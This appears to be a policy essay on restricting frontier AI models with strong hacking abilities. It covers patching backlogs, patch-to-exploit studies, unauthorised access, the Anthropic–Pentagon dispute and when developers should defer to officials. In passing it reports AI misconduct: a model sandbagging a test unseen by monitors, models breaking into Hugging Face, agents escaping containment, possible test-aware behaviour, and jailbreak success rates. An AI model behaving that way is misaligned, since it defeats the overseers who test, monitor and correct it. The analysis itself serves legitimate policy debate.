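### Fixing takes longer than finding

Some organisations with early access to Mythos Preview fixed flaws very quickly. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 security bugs in April, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* says that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively."

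Patching has gone much more slowly in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. By May 22, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to maintainers and knew of 97 patches (Coopersmith, 2026, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*). By November 2, it had reported 5,087 and knew of 629 patches (Anthropic, 2026). The backlog of reported but unpatched flaws had therefore tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,500. Maintainers were fixing roughly 23 a week, less than 1% of the backlog, compared with 10% in the example.

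The true rate is probably somewhat better, because some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it. Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), also says that high- and critical-severity bugs take two weeks to patch on average. That average presumably covers only the bugs already patched, which at the time were 75 of the 530 Anthropic had reported.

Many flaws have not reached a maintainer. By November Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94%, but Anthropic had reported only 1,862 of the reviewed findings to maintainers, which apparently leaves about 4,000 confirmed flaws unreported. It sent maintainers another 3,225 reports without outside review. Anthropic says human review limits the pace of reporting, and some maintainers have asked it to slow down because they need more time to design patches.

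Critics have taken these figures as a reason to doubt the whole programme. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote that there was "something fishy about the data" and objected to Anthropic's withholding of details. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, checked the programme's public ledger after nearly five months and found 202 fixed flaws, while Anthropic's dashboard listed 421. Of the flaws that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, and the maintainers only 51.3%. Garrity's employer, VulnCheck, sells vulnerability data, but these are simple counts from Anthropic's own records. They suggest that the head start has produced fewer important fixes than the headline figure of more than 10,000 serious flaws implies.

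This doesn't mean Anthropic should have released Mythos Preview to everyone. If maintainers' time is the bottleneck, a general release would mostly have sent more reports to the same tired volunteers. In that case, the restriction hardly slowed the maintainers, so it needed to slow attackers only a little to be worthwhile.

Companies that fix their own code, by contrast, can make good use of a strong model as soon as they get one, so a restriction slows their repairs. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's Claude Security tool used Opus 4.7, a generally available model, to patch more than 2,100 flaws. OpenAI has a scanning tool called Codex Security in its Daybreak programme. It reports that by June, human reviewers had marked more than 70,000 of the tool's findings as fixed and software had automatically marked over 500,000. A finding in a code scan can be trivial, so these figures aren't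 comparable with Anthropic's.

### How a patch can help an attacker

When a software maker releases a patch for a flaw, an attacker can study the patch to work out what the flaw was. Anyone who hasn't installed the patch is then vulnerable. This used to take scarce expertise, which gave users some time to update. In a June study by Anthropic, Mythos Preview built 8 working exploits from 18 recent Firefox patches. From 21 patches to the core of Windows, whose source code isn't public, it built 8 complete attacks that gave an ordinary account full control of the machine. According to The Decoder's summary, this took hours rather than the weeks people had assumed.

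Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) found in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* that attackers no longer need a restricted model to turn fixes into attacks. They gave GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download, access to Firefox fixes that Mozilla had published in its code but not yet shipped to users. For about $1,000 in computing, the model built an attack that could read any file on a computer once its user loaded a web page. According to *GLM 5.3 превращает исправления в уязвимости* (2026), a Russian news summary of the study, the method worked on all six Firefox releases between September 17 and October 26, taking 12 to 48 hours each time. The researchers spent about $100,000 trying the same on Chrome and failed.

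In each attack on Firefox, GLM-5.3 also found and used an unpublished flaw to escape the browser's sandbox. Mozilla fixed it on October 27, after the researchers reported it. Mozilla had used its early access to Mythos Preview about as fully as anyone could, yet six months later a free model still found a flaw it could exploit. The April fixes were still worth making, since each one removed something GLM-5.3 might have used. But the result is evidence against the idea that a head start lets defenders fix every flaw an attacker could use.

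A fix protects people only once they install it, and until then it may put them in more danger. A restricted phase that produces thousands of patches needs to leave users time to install them, but few accounts of the head start include that time.

### How long the lead lasts

Models with published weights are the natural measure of what attackers can get, because no developer can cut off access to them. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July, found that the best of them were four to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2 (released in June) matched Opus 4.6 (February) on short exercises, but only Opus 4.5 (the previous November) on simulated networks. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 had similar hacking ability.

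AISI warned that these results couldn't be used to predict how soon an open model would reproduce the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. Z.ai finished GLM-5.3 in August. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote for Anthropic that models with abilities like those of Mythos Preview "have now arrived", about five months after Mythos Preview was announced. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time.

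Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and an index from the research group Epoch AI is less alarming. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. GLM-5.3 was released in August, so those models would date from January or February, before Mythos Preview existed. The Decoder reported that Kimi K3, another leading Chinese model, trailed American models on exploits by a wide margin. Five months is therefore probably a low estimate of Mythos Preview's lead over open models. Still, the Firefox attacks show that a model can be useful to criminals well before it matches the best one.

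Five months would have been plenty of time to fix Mozilla's bugs, but by early November open-source maintainers had patched only about 12% of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them. The lead over hosted rivals was much shorter, since GPT-5.5 had roughly caught up by mid-May. AISI had already jailbroken GPT-5.5 by then, so an attacker with similar skill didn't have to wait for Z.ai's model.

### Unauthorised access to restricted models

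A restriction slows attackers only if it keeps them out. Outsiders from a group on Discord, a chat service, got into Mythos Preview on the day it was announced. According to Fortune (2026), which cited Bloomberg, one member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group used that person's access and guessed the model's location from details of Anthropic's past practices, which hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up. The group kept using the model and still had access about two weeks later, when the story came out. According to the headline of Tech Brew (2026), the group got the model before CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, did.

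The group reportedly did not use the model for attacks, and Anthropic said it had no evidence of any effect on its own systems. No one stole the weights, so Anthropic could still cut off the group's access. The incident did little known harm, but it shows that the security of a programme with about 50 partners depends on the staff of every contractor involved. It became public because the people responsible talked to a reporter, which a spy would not do.

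OpenAI has tightened access to Daybreak, which would make this sort of thing harder. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes identity checks, monitoring, legal attestations and a requirement that individual users have hardware security keys from September. Each of these measures also makes access a bit harder for legitimate defenders.

### Who pays for the delay

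Holding back a model most obviously hurts defenders who aren't partners. ORF Middle East, a think tank, objects that only a few hundred approved organisations have the most capable American models, and that no list can anticipate who will be attacked next. Hugging Face, for example, defended itself partly with GLM-5.2 when OpenAI's models broke into its systems in July, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

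Even approved defenders get different levels of access, because Daybreak has two tiers. Blue removes the outer safeguards from GPT-5.6 Sol, and Red adds the less restricted GPT-5.6-Cyber. On advanced requests, such as building a chain of exploits, GPT-5.6-Cyber complied with 95.0%, while Sol complied with 2.0% for Blue users and 1.5% for everyone else. OpenAI picked requests that look a lot like attacks, so Blue is still useful for reviewing code or investigating a break-in. But a defender who wants to prove that a flaw is exploitable will often need Red.

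Developers have tried to reduce this drawback. OpenAI has committed $1 billion in subsidised Daybreak access over six months for groups such as local governments, community banks and open-source maintainers. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) describes a programme in which security engineers check findings and help maintainers write patches. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak to Help Defenders Patch Flaws* reported that the programme included more than 30 projects, among them the programming languages Go and Python. Giving maintainers this help is a sensible response to their shortage of time, and it can work whether or not the public has the model.

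Withdrawing a model is worse than delaying its release, because people have come to depend on it. When Anthropic shut down Fable 5 in June, open-source developers lost a tool they were using to keep up with attackers, while attackers who were using something else lost nothing. As AI Village noted, many of those developers aren't American, but Americans run their software. An emergency might justify a withdrawal, but officials should count the developers' loss as a harm and not just an inconvenience.

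Restricted access also favours large firms. Cisco and Cloudflare, both Glasswing partners, sell security products, and start-ups have to compete with them without the best tool for finding flaws. There was a good reason to choose such companies, since one fix at Cloudflare protects a great many customers who will never use the model. But the unfairness becomes harder to defend the longer the restriction lasts.

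Finally, a company may still use a model internally when the public can't. The attack on Hugging Face happened during an internal test, so delaying a release would not have prevented it. According to LawAI, a legal research institute, Anthropic, Meta and AISI also disclosed serious failures to contain AI agents that summer. Its head of US policy, Mackenzie Arnold, called for compulsory incident reports and more visibility into internal use. Without such measures, a long restriction means that almost no one except the model's developers knows what it does.

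### Is a delay easier to undo than a release?

Supporters of caution can answer many of these objections by pointing out that a developer can end a four-week restriction if it turns out to be pointless, but nobody can recall published weights. AISI calls the resulting risk of misuse "persistent and irreversible".

This is a very good argument for delaying published weights, and Z.ai partly accepted it. In August the company held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability, and gave selected security partners access first, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary hold with the approach of OpenAI and Anthropic, which indefinitely require organisations to register for access to their strongest hacking models. But Anthropic's average for patching one serious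 bug is also two weeks, which leaves users almost no time to install the patch. Z.ai's partners could do little in that time beyond the most urgent repairs.

The argument is weaker for a hosted model, because the developer can withdraw it, although attackers will still know about the flaws they have already found. A delay isn't fully reversible either. If criminals break into a hospital during the delay, through a flaw the model would have found, ending the restriction won't recover the hospital's data. Temporary restrictions also tend to last when nobody has set conditions for ending them.

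Another reply is that general access would help attackers more than defenders. Papadatos, a critic of open release quoted by The Next Web, says a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Patching is slow, which supports his point. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can help stop millions more. He may be right about well-staffed technology companies, but most hospitals can't set up a new AI defence in the middle of an attack.

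The case for keeping options open doesn't necessarily favour long delays. In an essay on "radical optionality", Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of LawAI want governments to build up institutions, information and legal powers quickly, while avoiding overregulation for now. A government that followed their advice would be able to delay a dangerous release, and would also be better at recognising when a delay wasn't needed.

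### Three grounds for holding a model back

A capability threshold is the simplest ground for restricting a model. The June 2 executive order and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework both use one. Testers can apply it before anyone outside has the model, which is a great advantage, but it doesn't reflect what attackers already have. If the threshold stays where it is while open models improve, it will eventually restrict hosted models that are weaker than open ones. A threshold can also be too high, leaving out models that find flaws defenders would want a head start on fixing. OpenAI placed GPT-5.6-Cyber below the framework's Critical level, yet used it to find more than 400 flaws in one operating system's kernel that could give an intruder greater control.

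A marginal-uplift test is much closer to what matters in the worked example, where the delay helps only if attackers are worse off without the model. Anthropic relied on such a test when it called the June jailbreak minor. However, uplift varies by user, and the test requires a forecast, because a large uplift today may be gone by the time the partners have finished. The test also lets the least careful developer set the standard for the rest. If it considers only attackers, it misses the uplift a model gives defenders, which may be even larger.

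With a safeguard test, the developer holds the model back until strangers can't easily use its dangerous abilities. Anthropic applied this test when it kept Mythos Preview from the public and later launched Fable 5 behind much stronger classifiers. Unlike either of the other tests alone, this one lets most people use a model for ordinary work while its riskiest abilities stay restricted. But someone has to decide how strong the safeguards must be, and Anthropic and officials couldn't agree on that in June. Stricter classifiers also block more defensive work, and safeguards do little once someone has stolen or published the weights.

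The tests work better together. A capability threshold is a reasonable way to decide which models need a closer look. If such a model would give attackers little beyond what they can already download, holding it back mainly hurts defenders. If it would give them a lot, the developer can let partners use the version without safeguards first, then release the model widely once its safeguards hold up. Whoever imposes the restriction should also say at the start what would end it. One obvious condition is that attackers can freely use an equally capable tool, because from then on the restriction slows only defenders.

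## What happens when officials accept more risk than the developer?

Governments can press companies to supply models as well as to withhold them. In early 2026, the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to let it use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to permit two uses, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk. One federal court found that designation unlawful, while another upheld a parallel designation under a different law. A similar conflict could arise inside a company if officials have no objection to a model but some of the people who built it do.

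### The uses Anthropic refused

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic dropped many of its ordinary restrictions for them, and by January 2026 its terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. Anthropic still banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, which roughly means an AI system attacking people without a human making the decision.

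The Pentagon didn't object to these bans at first. According to the August ruling of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, the department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn, while discussing a wider deployment, the department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". On January 9 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the department to put similar wording in all its AI contracts.

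Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had different reasons for each ban. He thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could do. This is the kind of safety judgement that developers make before any release, and better test results could change it. On surveillance, he argued that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, and that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible. The point about the law is a political judgement, and a company doesn't gain expertise in it by building a model.

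Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing private industry, to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first treats Anthropic as a danger to the military and the second as indispensable to it.

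Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation.

### What the designation bars

Hegseth's announcement went much further than the formal documents that followed. He wrote that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have barred a firm that sold boots to the army from using Claude to answer customer emails.

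The formal designation, dated March 3, rests on two laws. Under the older one, the Pentagon barred Anthropic from supplying products or services for national security systems, such as those used for intelligence or commanding forces. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the designation under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, restricts both the military's own use of Claude and contractors' use of it for Pentagon work. The Pentagon told its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

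Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. More than a hundred business customers told the company they were worried about being associated with it. One partner switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which is unrelated to defence.

### The Pentagon's case

Hegseth objected to a supplier having any say over lawful military operations. Anthropic, unlike the president and the Congress that writes the law, is not elected. If every AI company could add its own limits, commanders would face different rules for each tool, and a company could change its limits during a war. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, said Anthropic's leaders told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. If his account is accurate, a military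 planner would understandably find that unacceptable.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, made the argument more moderately. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), he accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he thought the California court had paid too little attention to the uncertainty created when a "mission-critical AI vendor" keeps control over lawful uses.

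The Pentagon also argued that a supplier that can alter its model is itself a risk. Michael wrote in a memo on March 2 that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. This turned out to be wrong. Anthropic gave evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it can't reach, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and can't see what the military asks the model.

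The government then made a better argument, that Anthropic could secretly build its moral views into a model before delivering it. Training does shape what a model refuses to do, and testers might miss a behaviour that appears only in rare situations. OpenAI found that Astra could deliberately do badly on a test without its monitors noticing, which makes this worry more plausible. But any developer could secretly build its views into a model. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so it was left only with the claim that Anthropic in particular could not be trusted.

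### Anthropic's reply

Amodei agreed that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions. He said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation, and he repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The bans were also purely contractual, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them, so a commander who broke them would have risked a legal dispute rather than a sudden loss of service.

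Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, told the appeals court in May that the government can choose not to buy the model if it doesn't meet the government's needs. This is Anthropic's best argument, because it leaves the government in full control of its own operations. It also separates two questions that Hegseth treated as one, since the Pentagon can insist on unrestricted tools without punishing a company that won't sell them.

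A Pentagon spokesperson denied any interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons without human involvement, WFMD reported. If that is true, the bans would have restricted the military little in practice, and the two sides were fighting mostly over a principle and over who would decide what counts as "mass surveillance" in a borderline case.

### How other developers settled

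Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of the break between the Pentagon and Anthropic. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) says the contract allows use for all lawful purposes and refers to existing law and Pentagon policy on surveillance and on human control of weapons. OpenAI also runs the models on its own cloud, keeps control of their safeguards and involves staff with security clearances. After public criticism, it added a term against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. According to press reports, xAI and Google also accepted lawful-use terms.

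In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater". OpenAI's deal does protect less than Anthropic's terms against a change in the law or in Pentagon policy, because much of it depends on current law and policy. But it gives OpenAI practical control over a running model, which Anthropic never had. If the Pentagon seriously feared that suppliers would interfere with their models, it should have found OpenAI's terms more worrying than Anthropic's.

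### Why two courts disagreed

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because the Pentagon had used two laws against it. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. She found that officials had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its public criticism, and had punished it without giving it a chance to respond.

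Her evidence on motive was strong. The government's record showed no concern about Anthropic as a supply chain risk until the dispute became public. Michael's memo then attributed the growing danger partly to Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". On March 4, the day after Hegseth formally designated the company, Michael emailed Amodei a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here," which would be an unusual thing to tell someone he suspected of sabotage.

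Lin also found that the designation didn't fit the law, which Congress passed to keep hostile "adversaries" from sabotaging military systems. The Pentagon had skipped required steps, and its record didn't show what less intrusive measures it had considered. But Anthropic lost its claim that Trump's order violated the separation of powers, and Lin stressed that the Pentagon may choose any supplier it likes.

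The federal appeals court in Washington took a different view from the start, refusing in April to suspend the designation under the 2018 law. It weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference in military procurement during a war. The judges also acknowledged that Anthropic's refusal had prompted the designation, according to the order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

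On September 25 the D.C. Circuit ruled against Anthropic by two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the department had "ample support" for finding that continued use of Claude posed a national security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Katsas considered it part of the secretary's job to weigh the risks of new technology, and found that Hegseth had broken neither the Act nor the Constitution. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she did not think Anthropic met the Act's definition of a supply chain risk.

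| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of the military code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who might cause the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld, 2–1 |
| Next step | Government expected to appeal | Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case |

The courts disagreed partly because of how the laws are worded, since "any person" can include an American company with no hostile intent. But they also reached opposite conclusions about the Constitution.

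A secretary could apply much the same reasoning as the majority to any AI developer, because they all influence their models through training. In its October 13 petition, Anthropic objects that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without evidence of bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which had backed Anthropic in court, made a similar complaint in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the judges for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words describe a different sort of threat.

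Rehearings by a full court are rare, but Morse thinks this one is likely (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). He points to three major cases since 2018 in which the same court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. The court had not announced a decision when he wrote on November 20. In the meantime, the Pentagon can keep excluding Anthropic. Michael had already announced on September 3, a week after losing in California, that the company was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk" (Washington Examiner, *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*, 2026).

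### One government, several policies

While the Pentagon was trying to remove Claude, other parts of the government wanted to use Mythos. According to news reports that Lin cited, by mid-April the White House budget office was preparing rules to let agencies use the model, and NASA and the NSA had begun deploying it. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, whose leaders had called the model's developer an unacceptable threat.

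At the end of April the White House opposed wider access to Mythos, partly to protect the government's own use of it. In the first week of June the Pentagon reaffirmed its designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk (Miller, 2026, *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told*). A week later the Commerce Department issued the export order that led Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

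Some of these positions are consistent. A government can reasonably want to use a model that is very good at hacking while keeping it from others, and an agency can use one to search for software flaws without trusting it to guide a missile. The NSA's use of Mythos is much harder to reconcile with a real fear that Anthropic would sabotage its own products, and Lin counted the government's interest in Mythos as evidence against that fear. This is a practical difficulty for developers because officials may disagree about a model, and in the spring of 2026 Anthropic could not have satisfied all of them.

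### When staff doubt a model that officials allow

The Pentagon dispute concerned how one customer could use a model, but employees may also doubt whether their company should release a model at all, even if officials are content. On November 24, 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many staff at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies reportedly had models far more powerful than their public ones, and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

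OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

These employees have seen evidence that almost no outsiders have. But Axios gave no number beyond "many", and people with serious worries are probably more likely than their colleagues to talk to a reporter. Axios also did not report that officials had cleared the models. Officials may not have examined them, since the government's voluntary review is for models close to launch. The report is therefore better evidence of a coming conflict than of one that has already happened.

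No US law requires a company to sell a model to the public, so either developer could withhold one regardless of what officials thought. Both have done something similar. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from general release before any official is known to have asked, and OpenAI delayed Astra under its own rules. Refusing to supply the military is riskier, as Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act showed. He never carried out the threat, so no court has decided whether that law could force a developer to remove its restrictions.

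### What the companies' own rules require

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework makes no exception for government-approved models, so its safeguard requirements for High and Critical models would still apply. However, the April 2025 version lets OpenAI relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, say publicly that it is adjusting its requirements, and judge that the adjustment won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

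That version also poorly addresses the employees' reported worries. Its thresholds cover biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself. It lists models undermining safeguards or hiding their abilities only as research topics, with no thresholds that would stop a release. A model that was hard to control would therefore cross a threshold only if it was also dangerous in one of the covered areas.

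Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy no longer commits the company to pause on its own. TIME's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026) reported that the company would still delay development if its leaders believed it was ahead of its competitors and the risk of catastrophe was significant. OpenAI and Anthropic have been launching rival models within weeks of each other, so neither may ever be sure it is ahead. The policy allows Anthropic to hold back in other circumstances but doesn't require it to.

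At both companies, management makes the final decision. California's SB 53 gives concerned staff some leverage, but not much if the company's framework doesn't cover the danger they're worried about.

### Why clearance for hacking covers so little

The June 2 executive order requires benchmarks only for hacking, so clearance under it doesn't have to cover biological weapons. CAISI can examine other dangers under its separate agreements with developers, but outsiders no longer see its reports.

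Hacking tests also don't measure what reportedly worries staff, which is whether a developer can control its model. Testers tell a model to attack something and measure how far it gets. To judge control, they need to know what it does when nobody has told it to attack. A good score on the exercises OpenAI's models were attempting in July would not have predicted their break-in at Hugging Face.

Stopping people from misusing a model and stopping the model itself from misbehaving also require different remedies. Officials may be satisfied that a model's classifiers will keep outsiders from getting help with an attack, and the classifiers may do this very well. But they do little about a model that misbehaves in the developer's own systems, where staff often test it with reduced safeguards, or one that has learned to behave well only when it detects a test.

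Even on hacking, a lack of objections from officials is weak evidence that they consider a model safe, since, according to Anthropic, nobody objected to Fable 5 before its launch.

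## When should a developer follow officials who disagree with its safety judgement?

A developer should usually go along with officials who ask for a short delay, even when it thinks they are wrong. It should need much more persuading if they want it to accept a risk it considers too high. If officials issue a legal order, the developer should normally obey while it challenges the order in court. How far it should comply and how strongly it should object depend on facts such as what evidence officials have shown it and whether they treat its competitors the same way.

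### Reasons to defer

Elected officials have a much better claim than unelected chief executives like Sam Altman or Dario Amodei to decide how much risk the public should bear, and voters can remove a government that chooses badly. This argument is strongest when officials act under a law that Congress wrote for the purpose, and weaker when a White House office phones a company, because Congress never gave that office authority over model releases.

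Officials may also know things they can't reveal. The NSA might learn that a foreign spy agency has been trying to get into a model, and might lose its source if it explained how it knew. The developer couldn't discover this by testing the model. But an official with no evidence can claim to have secret evidence. Officials can reduce this problem by briefing a few of the developer's employees who have security clearances. OpenAI has such staff, and the Pentagon had given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance before their dispute.

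A developer loses money every week it holds back a finished model, and people who want a model to be safe are more likely to conclude that it is. A company that calls its own model too dangerous to sell is usually arguing against its interests, so it deserves more trust than one that calls its model safe. The exception is when talk of danger works as advertising. In June, Amodei called for the government to have the power to block dangerous models, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would call his frightening scenarios a marketing ploy.

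Most of the people who would suffer from a bad release have no say in it. A hacker could use the model to steal patient records from a hospital that has never bought anything from the developer. Governments exist partly to protect these people, though the US government doesn't answer to those who live in other countries, such as Britain.

### Reasons not to defer

Whether a developer should follow officials depends on which of them knows more about the question they disagree on. The developer usually knows its model better, because it has trained the model and tested it for months, whereas the Commerce Department's testing centre has few resources. In the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic tried Amazon's problems on a range of other models, and officials never published a comparable test. However, the NSA probably knows more than Anthropic about what a skilled attacker could do with a jailbreak.

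Officials also have their own interests. A federal judge found that they had retaliated against Anthropic for criticising the Pentagon. When the White House opposed wider access to Mythos Preview in April, David Sacks and other officials believed that Anthropic had less computing capacity than its competitors, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*. If an agency worries that wider access would slow its own service, it can't judge impartially who else should have the model.

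In 2026 officials also gave few reasons for what they wanted. A company that doesn't know why officials object can't fix the problem, or point out a mistake if the officials have made one. On June 12, Anthropic had to respond to a report that it believed, but didn't know, was the basis for the government's order.

Finally, a company that gives in once may find it harder to refuse the next time. OpenAI evidently worried about this when it let officials approve its early customers for GPT-5.6. By July the administration was reportedly choosing early users for both leading developers, but in September OpenAI put Astra on general sale within days of its limited launch. Refusing also sets a precedent, because officials who get nowhere with modest requests may conclude that only orders work. On June 12 they moved from requests to orders in an afternoon.

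### Raz's test of authority

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz offered a way of deciding between these arguments. In *The Problem of Authority*, he argues that an authority is legitimate if people act better on the reasons they already have by following it than by relying on their own judgement. For example, a swimmer already has a reason not to drown, and if the lifeguard knows the currents, the swimmer is more likely to stay safe by obeying the red flag than by studying the waves.

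The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) sets out several conditions that Raz added. One is that an authority should base its instructions mainly on reasons that already apply to the people receiving them. A developer already has reason to keep its model from criminals, so an official who asks for a delay on those grounds meets this condition. An official who wants to keep the developer's computing power for his own agency probably doesn't.

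A legitimate instruction also replaces a person's own weighing of the reasons. The swimmer follows the flag rather than treating it as one more consideration alongside her own judgement of the waves. Critics object that it can't be rational to ignore the facts of a particular case. Raz replied that people should depart from an instruction when it is clearly wrong and otherwise follow it without reconsidering the case.

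Sometimes it matters that a person makes a decision herself, even if somebody else would choose better. The encyclopedia's example is choosing a present for a parent. A more serious example might be a company's refusal to help build weapons that kill without human approval.

Authority under this test is piecemeal. The NSA could have it on whether foreign spies are trying to reach Mythos 5, while the Pentagon had none on whether Claude was reliable enough to choose targets. For a developer, four facts matter most:

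- whether officials have relevant information that the company can't get
- whether their earlier judgements turned out to be right
- whether they are acting for the reason they give
- whether several companies need to act together

Raz thought the ability to secure coordination was a major source of political authority, perhaps the main one. His view fits frontier AI well. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally because less careful rivals might carry on. A company in that position can address its safety concerns better by following a rule that binds every developer than by following its judgement alone.

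Secrecy makes the test harder to apply. Placani (2021) explains in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability* that, on Raz's account, people must be able to form reliable beliefs about whether an authority is legitimate. She doubts that they often can. A developer that hears only "national security" can't tell whether the agency knows something or is guessing. Officials who give no reasons may still be right, but the developer has less justification for relying on them. It would help if the agency's past warnings had proved accurate, or if officials briefed company staff who hold security clearances.

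Someone can also pass the test without having rightful authority. The philosopher Thomas Christiano imagines George, who opposes the Nazis but agrees to run their chemical weapons factory because he would do it worse than anyone else. George has good reason to slow down their weapons production, and he does so by following their orders. It would still be absurd to conclude that the Nazis have rightful authority over him. A company that faces a shutdown may likewise have a good reason to obey officials, even if they have no rightful authority over it.

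Democracy causes the opposite difficulty, because a law can deserve obedience even when a company would have made a better decision on its own. Rondel (2012), in *Raz on Authority and Democracy*, argues that democratic authority can't rest entirely on the quality of its decisions, and *Legitimacy, Democracy and Razian Authority* also rejects Raz's thesis as a test of democratic legitimacy. Both are right. Raz's test is useful for deciding how much to trust an official's request, but it shouldn't be a company's only basis for obeying the law.

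### The unilateralist's curse

Thomas Austin, a landowner, brought about two dozen European rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many others could have done so before him but hadn't. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses Austin to illustrate a general problem. Suppose several people can each do something that affects everybody, and each will do it if she thinks it is for the best. Even if they all mean well and their errors are as likely to be pessimistic as optimistic, the most optimistic person decides for everyone, because only one of them has to act.

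In the model, each person's estimate is the true value of the action plus a random error. If the action is bad by one standard deviation of that error, a person acting alone goes ahead about 16% of the time. With four people, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50%.

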